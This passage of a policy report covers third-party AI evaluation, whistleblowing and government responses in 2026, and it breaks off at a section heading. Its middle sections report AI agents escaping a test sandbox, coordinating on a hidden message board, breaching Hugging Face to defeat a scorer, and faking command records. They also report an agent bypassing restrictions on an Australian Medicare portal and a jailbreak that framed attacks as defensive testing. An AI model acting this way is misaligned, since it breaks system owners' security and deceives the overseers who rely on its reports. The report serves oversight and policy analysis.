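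For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the group assess the risks from AI agents the companies use internally. METR stated that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where marked in the text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR noted that it had read five passages missing from Anthropic's public report and had tried to mark where private evidence influenced its view. An official who reads such a statement can't see the withheld evidence, but knows it exists and can ask for it.

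An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Officials shouldn't read the lack of a formal assessment as a pass or a fail.

Practice varies partly because there are no common rules. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members differed in how they used outside assessors and that few organisations could do the work. The EU's Code of Practice sets some minimum terms for companies that sign it. They must usually hire qualified external evaluators and give them adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules.

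### Testing without permission

Researchers who use only the public product have accepted the developer's terms of service but signed no special agreement. In 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the kind of testing that finds safeguard failures, according to 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI*. A company could suspend a researcher's account without explaining why or hearing an appeal, so researchers who relied on the same account for other work had a good reason not to run such tests.

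More than 200 researchers signed an open letter that year asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish research done in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against account bans. A researcher needs both, because a company can end her work by closing her account without suing her. Mearian reported in Computerworld that OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

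These promises bind only the company that makes them, and it can change them. Speakers at a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) noted that software security has had such protections for longer. Yet security researchers still face problems. In June 2026, the Three Buddy Problem podcast episode *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* (2026) accused Microsoft of threatening people who look for flaws in its products.

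Shayne Longpre and co-authors made a fuller proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended three changes:

1. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing, so that developers could reproduce and sort the reports more easily.
2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, with legal safe harbour for the people reporting them.
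3. A shared system would send each report to everyone it might affect, since a jailbreak for one model often works on others.

The proposal would have helped in June, because a standard report would have given officials the conditions of Amazon's test in writing, and a shared system would have prompted other developers to try the technique on their own models. But it would not have shown officials how dangerous the result was. It would also increase the number of reports, many of them trivial, and somebody would have to pay people to read them.

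Existing bounty programmes are narrower. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 on HackerOne for a universal jailbreak of a new set of safeguards. A technique like Amazon's, which Anthropic considered narrow, would not have qualified. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks that year put participants' prompts and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Bounties therefore encourage outsiders to report to the developer, but some restrict them from sharing their findings with anyone else.

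### Whistleblowers

Employees often know more than any outside tester and have more to lose by talking. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and independent organisations, VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported. In May 2024, OpenAI had removed clauses that required staff to stay silent and allowed the company to cancel their stock options, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

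California's SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reported a universal jailbreak might qualify, but one who reported Amazon's finding probably would not. The act doesn't protect contractors, so it leaves out most outside testers.

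A federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, does apply to contractors. It gives people immunity under trade secret law for telling an official something in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a weak safeguard usually violates no law. In the EU, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects contractors as well as employees, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act.

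None of this would clearly protect an employee who spoke to an outside evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three staff, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages.

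The firings may discourage others either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, so an evaluator with broad formal access may still learn little if staff are afraid to talk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

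As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

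Evaluators had published their own conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation.

By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to much of this for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. METR is in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's.

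OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table combines the terms reported for both companies.

| Evaluator and host | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company hardware, office space and access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
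| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Own findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
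| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also can't read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that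 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Under Apollo's terms, a concern raised by an OpenAI employee may go unpublished. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an approved engineer mentions a failed safeguard, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because a company that often refused would look as if it were hiding something.

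None of the reported terms gives an evaluator the right to take an urgent finding privately to officials. METR may publish what it learns at Anthropic, and officials can read it. But a report takes time to write and redact, and publication is a poor way to warn them about a flaw that attackers could use that day.

METR talks to governments in other ways. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about incidents involving AI agents, and METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office. Those contacts would make it easier for METR to find the right official, if its agreements let it speak.

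### What evaluators stand to lose

Altman and Amodei both chose their own evaluators, who will want to be invited back. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that many assessors are small and can come to depend on one AI company for contracts, and that staff may own shares in a company they assess or hope to work there later. Research on financial auditors has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, overlooked signs of fraud before the energy company collapsed.

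Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator has a similar problem. It picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In their open letter, the evaluators had argued against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company. Goodfire reportedly turned down a takeover worth more than $5 billion from OpenAI, its host. That suggests some independence, but also that the relationship could turn commercial again.

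METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, though it uses a lot of free computing from them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' fees, but it still needs their permission for access. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The two groups told Reuters that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, although they stood by their findings.

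That admission is to their credit, and it shows that independent funding doesn't remove the conflict. An evaluator who offends a developer may lose the chance to find the next problem, so even one who cares only about safety has a reason to be tactful.

### What Amazon's interests predict

Amazon had more interests in Anthropic than any contracted evaluator did, though it was not one itself. It had invested $13 billion since 2023 and planned to put in up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. An investor would normally want a problem repaired quietly. Taking Fable offline threatened Anthropic's revenue and its planned stock market listing, so if Amazon had acted only as an investor, it would be expected to tell Anthropic and no one else.

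Bad news about Anthropic would probably have lost Amazon money overall, even if it let Amazon buy its next shares more cheaply. If the price of those shares had not yet been fixed and fell by 10%, $20 billion would buy shares previously worth about $22.2 billion, a gain of $2.2 billion. But Amazon would also lose 10% on the shares it already held, which were probably worth well over $22.2 billion because Anthropic's valuation had risen enormously since Amazon first invested.

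As a cloud distributor, Amazon had good reason to test Fable, since its customers would be using the model. It would also want Anthropic to fix any flaw without withdrawing the product. Its interest as a distributor explains the test and the report to Anthropic better than it explains the calls to Washington.

Amazon also competes with Anthropic. It has its own AI products and has invested in Anthropic's rivals, as TweakTown's *Anthropic's own $13 billion investor helped get the White House to ban* points out. A competitor might test Anthropic's models harder than others, or describe an ordinary weakness as unusual. In her account of Amazon's report, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security mentions only three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, all made by Anthropic. If Amazon tested no others, its report could not have shown officials whether rival models would behave the same way.

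That fits a competitor's interest, but it also fits a distributor checking the Claude models it sells. Andy Jassy reportedly raised concerns about every laboratory's models, which makes it less likely that he was trying to single out a rival.

Amazon's role as a supplier and adviser to the government is probably the best explanation for the calls. It sells cloud services to public agencies and says that governments often seek its advice on security. If attackers had later used the technique, and officials had found out that Amazon knew, the company would have looked careless or worse. Such an adviser risks little by reporting a minor flaw but could lose a great deal by staying silent about a major one, so we would expect Amazon to report too much rather than too little, even if it had no wish to hurt Anthropic.

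Amazon's decision to go to officials doesn't show what its motive was, and it isn't good evidence that the flaw was serious. Even though the report went against Amazon's own investment, the company wasn't necessarily very worried, because its other interests could have outweighed that investment. Officials needed to examine the finding itself to judge how serious the flaw was.

### What Moussouris's interests predict

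Moussouris has fewer interests in the case, and they don't all favour the same conclusion. Anthropic chose her, and even if it didn't pay her, it could predict her view from her earlier work on export controls and expect a favourable review without asking for one. Her opinion is therefore weaker evidence than the same opinion from a randomly chosen expert, even if she was completely honest.

Her firm helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, so AI models that find more flaws may bring it more customers. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, which gave her a reason to be polite about the department's order, and she still called it "heavy-handed and hasty".

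After the controls ended, she also criticised Anthropic in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, describing the new safeguards as "friendly fire" against defenders. Someone trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that. Her long-standing belief that restrictions on security tools hurt defenders explains both articles better than any financial interest does. That belief might still have led her to underestimate what attackers could do with the technique.

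A second outside expert reached a similar view. Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this information was far from dangerous. It's unclear how much of the report he had seen.

### Checks that matter more than motives

Replication is the most useful check because it doesn't depend on the motives of whoever made the claim. Another laboratory can test Amazon's claim that the bypass works by entering the same prompts into Fable and seeing whether it produces the same code. If a rival's model also produces that code, this supports Anthropic's claim that the technique added nothing. A phone call is not enough for either test, because both require the full prompts and settings.

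But replication can check only the tests that somebody chose to report. It can't show whether Amazon left out rival models or whether harder tasks would have given a worse result. Even a sound test may not show how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the settings tested. An official should therefore ask a second tester to vary the test as well as repeat it.

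Publication exposes a finding to people with opposing interests, who will look for different mistakes. Publication in June would have let Anthropic's rivals and critics check its comparison with other models. A partly redacted version would have been enough for much of that checking, especially after Moussouris had publicly described the central prompt.

Several proposals aim to create more neutral assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest paying assessors from a pooled fund, so that none depends on one company. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, outside experts would evaluate whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that this would create a market for independent verification. A market would bring in more assessors, but if developers could choose among them, the more lenient ones might get the most work. Having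 a public body assign the assessors would avoid that.

In June, CAISI, the obvious neutral assessor for an urgent report, would have been checking the case for an order that its own department's Secretary wanted to issue. Officials could also have asked the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, to repeat Amazon's test. That would have meant showing the jailbreak to a foreign government, but the answer would have come from people with no stake in Amazon, Anthropic or the order.

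## Reports of AI agents breaking into real systems, and how governments responded

No one is known to have used the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June to attack a real system. But on 11 July, less than two weeks after Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so it can carry out a long series of actions without a person approving each one. Agents running on Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into real organisations during tests, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website.

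These agents did what officials had feared someone might do with Fable 5, yet governments responded less forcefully. Legislators sent letters and proposed bills, Australia reviewed its laws, and the companies paused some of their own work. No published account of these incidents mentions an export-control order in response, but there could have been one, because Commerce doesn't publish is-informed letters. An order like the one in June would be hard to hide because customers around the world would lose a product, but a letter about a model that only OpenAI's staff could use might never become public.

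### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking in its public products to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on keeping the agents off the internet.

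According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They found login credentials left exposed online and used some to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that it had told law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the attack. Its engineers had tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs contained real attack code. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Katie Moussouris had warned in June that safeguards would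 hinder defenders in this way.

OpenAI was slower to work out what had happened. On 17 July, as a customer of Hugging Face, it asked the company whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring system flagged agents in its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack the next day. By 23 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

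OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop the agents:

- On 26 May, agents in training used a flaw to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
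- On 5 July, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the package software. OpenAI shut the compromised system down, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day.

OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have prompted it to respond earlier. The missed warnings were the main news in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and became the basis of Congress's later complaints.

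### What the independent investigators added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research each published the same joint report that day, so the two publications count as one independent account of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents behaved and why.

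They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not question the main model behind the attack, to which OpenAI had blocked access, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

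OpenAI did not disclose in its July announcement how many agents were involved. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with safeguards.

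The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July statement that its models broke in to get the test's solutions. According to the investigators, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but expected the automated scorer to check whether they had obtained them properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get past the check. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

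At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned fooling the scorer, not people. In California, a developer may have to report a model that deceives it, but it's unclear whether fooling the developer's scoring software counts. Axios reported that state laws don't capture what happened at Hugging Face.

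The three investigators had too much material to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had handled the incident.

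OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the authors paraphrased other passages. They said that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Officials who want to know when OpenAI learned of the problem have to rely on OpenAI's own account. Senator Josh Hawley wrote that the company had known its agents were behaving badly and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that the independent assessment did not determine when OpenAI became aware. OpenAI's chronology partly supports Hawley, because staff linked the activity to the test on 27 June and let it run. But OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders who handle incidents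 did not see the significance of the message board.

METR wants later investigations to also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it also sees value in quicker, narrower reports like the one it wrote.

### Incidents in other companies' tests

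Outside testers found other cases. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice broken the limits of its cybersecurity tests by using real external accounts and services, according to a letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office. The agents did not need to do this to complete the task. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, identified a separate incident. OpenAI later said that the incidents found by the two testers were not connected to the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

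The British government learned of the problem as soon as its own testers did. Irregular may have needed OpenAI's permission to tell officials, if its contract resembles OpenAI's published testing agreements.

In May, a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls this the first known incident in which a model left a test on its own and entered real systems. Anthropic's models may have done so earlier. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some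 of its riskier training for several weeks.

Commerce lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 on 30 June but reserved the right to restore them. A month later, Anthropic announced that the model had been involved in real intrusions. The accounts of the incident don't mention Commerce restoring the restrictions.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents had entered a government system three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the company did not find out until August. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent got past the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public information from the portal. OpenAI said it found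 no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past behaviour and found the intrusion, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In late November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a detailed timeline from them.

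Early press reports dated the access to 18 June. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. But that count mixes time zones, because the access took place on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in eastern Australia. If both dates are Australian, the delay was 83 days:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
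- OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after that.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would shorten only the second period. If Australia had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the event. To shorten the rest of the delay, either OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better or Services Australia would have had to notice the intrusion.

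The notice was easy to miss because OpenAI's security team described a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the intrusion. By contrast, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US Treasury Secretary within days, although it involved no intrusion.

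OpenAI had better contacts in the Australian government than the email suggests. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but it could have reached senior officials much sooner if it had treated the intrusion as a matter for them.

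Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman and was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Both positions are reasonable, since the agent took little of value but the government did not learn of the breach for months.

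### How the delays compare

The table sets these incidents beside the Fable jailbreak. Dates for the Medicare case are Australian.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak | 9 to 11 June | By about 11 June, from Amazon | 11 June in most accounts, from Amazon | 12 June |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; by 23 July for OpenAI's role | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July for OpenAI's role |
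| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's three breaches | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face told the police within five days of the first break-in, at least four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. As the victim, Hugging Face had noticed the attack, wanted help and had no confidentiality agreement with the attacker. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion into its systems, so it depended entirely on OpenAI to search old records and decide whom to tell.

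### The official inquiries

In Washington, Congress reacted first. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner had proposed before the announcement that companies submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release, and he cited the attack as proof that this was needed.

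On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and complained that it had seemingly failed to detect the attack while it was happening. After the August reports, Rep. Casar's office objected in a second letter that the attack had been much larger than OpenAI's first disclosures suggested.

Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September. He asked 16 questions, demanded records of how OpenAI handled rogue behaviour, and set a 1 October deadline, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

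An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including on incident reporting, as Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported. A reporting law would also bind OpenAI's competitors and make clear which official to contact, though asking for one while explaining a late report can seem opportunistic.

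The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

Australia went furthest towards changing its rules. In early October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Anthropic also appeared, and both companies told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

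On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It plans safety standards for developers and a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, with legislation due in 2027. It released the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

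Some headlines overstated what the government had accepted. One recommendation was to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, and another was to develop options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. The offence would cover a company that had not taken reasonable steps to stop its model's harmful activity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Albanese said standards due by the end of 2026 would require companies to notify the government properly, but did not make clear how long they would have.

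HeadTopics says the intrusion broke no current law, but there is little evidence for that. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open what an investigation would have found.

### Why officials did not repeat the June order

In the published accounts, no official explains why Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June but apparently did not restrict OpenAI's in July. Any explanation is therefore partly inference, but some fit the evidence much better than others.

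Lutnick had framed the June order around foreign access, which export law controls. But there is no sign that a foreign user took part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents carried it out while working on a test OpenAI had given them.

This difference is well documented. The foreign-access theory explains why an order would have been a less natural response, but it doesn't show that Commerce lacked the power to issue one. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale to foreigners, and the attack was better evidence of what the model could do without safeguards than Amazon's report was for Fable 5. If Commerce had read its powers as broadly as it did in June, it could have claimed a risk that foreign intelligence services would get hold of the model.

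The difference between a public product and an internal test is a better-supported explanation. In June, controls on Fable 5 removed a model that anyone could use. In July, most of the agents ran on a research model that had no customers and OpenAI never intended to release. An export licence requirement would not have stopped American staff from running the same test again. Lieu and Moran's bill is aimed at that problem and would let officials order a shutdown whatever the users' nationality.

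The safeguards that protect OpenAI's customers were also off during the test. OpenAI argued that its normal monitoring would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought its cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although they did not test this. Officials could therefore believe that the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol was safe enough, whereas Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards while they were on. But the internal model did as much harm to Hugging Face as a public one would have.

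OpenAI's cooperation may also have helped by leaving officials with less to force the company to do. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July, and let outside investigators in. In June, by contrast, officials had blamed the order mainly on Dario Amodei's response.

The contrast is real, but its effect on the July outcome is conjecture. OpenAI also gave up less by cooperating, since it was switching off a research prototype while Amodei was being asked to withdraw his main new product. OpenAI did not cooperate equally well with everyone, since Australia had to wait 29 days. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, may have eased the pressure by saying he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", a remark quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

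Later company pauses fit the same pattern. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also postponed a new model a few days after Albanese's announcement, citing safety. If companies stop work on their own, officials have less need to order them to stop, but the companies also decide when to start again.

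Political hostility towards Anthropic is the explanation with the weakest support, although the administration was already fighting the company over Pentagon contracts. If hostility had been enough to produce an order, Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July would have been an excellent opportunity for another one. The disclosure involved one of the same models and, unlike the earlier case, real victims.

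This test isn't conclusive either. By then Anthropic had made commitments to Commerce, and officials had spent weeks answering criticism of the June order, so they may have been reluctant to issue another. The White House had also been willing to restrain OpenAI less formally. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 22 July that, after the order against Anthropic, the White House had told OpenAI to pause releasing more powerful models. This probably refers to the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, which came before the Hugging Face attack.

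Who received each report may also matter. In June, a large government supplier took its finding to the Treasury Secretary while intelligence agencies were reportedly already pressing for export controls. Hugging Face went to the police, and OpenAI wrote to an Australian inbox for software flaws. There is no public evidence that anyone took either incident to BIS, or that BIS officials had a proposal ready that either incident could have supported.

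## How companies' reports on model copying and misuse bear on chip export rules

Well before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, AI companies had also been giving Washington evidence about what Chinese users were doing with their models. Anthropic used some of it to argue for tighter controls on chips, which fit export law more naturally than chatbots do because they have to be physically shipped. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had its own evidence and better access to the president than Anthropic had.

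### A spying campaign run through Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers split the attacks into small tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. They got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few decisions in each attack.

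Anthropic took these figures from activity on its own servers, so outsiders couldn't recalculate them. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", but published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other security firms could check. It had noticed the hackers in mid-September and spent the next ten days banning accounts, warning victims and working with the authorities, so some officials knew about the campaign well before the public did.

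In the report, Anthropic asked other developers to share information about threats and strengthen their safeguards, but it did not ask for chip controls. Anthropic then testified at a House Homeland Security Committee hearing in December.

The campaign is weak evidence for restricting chips, because the hackers needed only accounts with an American company. A ban on selling chips to China would not have stopped them, though better identity checks might have. An indirect argument for chip controls is that spies who use an American model risk being caught by the company that runs it, so they would presumably prefer to run their own, which requires chips. How many they need depends on the model and the number of attacks. A group can run a downloaded open-weight model on a few servers, so chip controls would limit large campaigns more than small ones.

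### Copying by distillation

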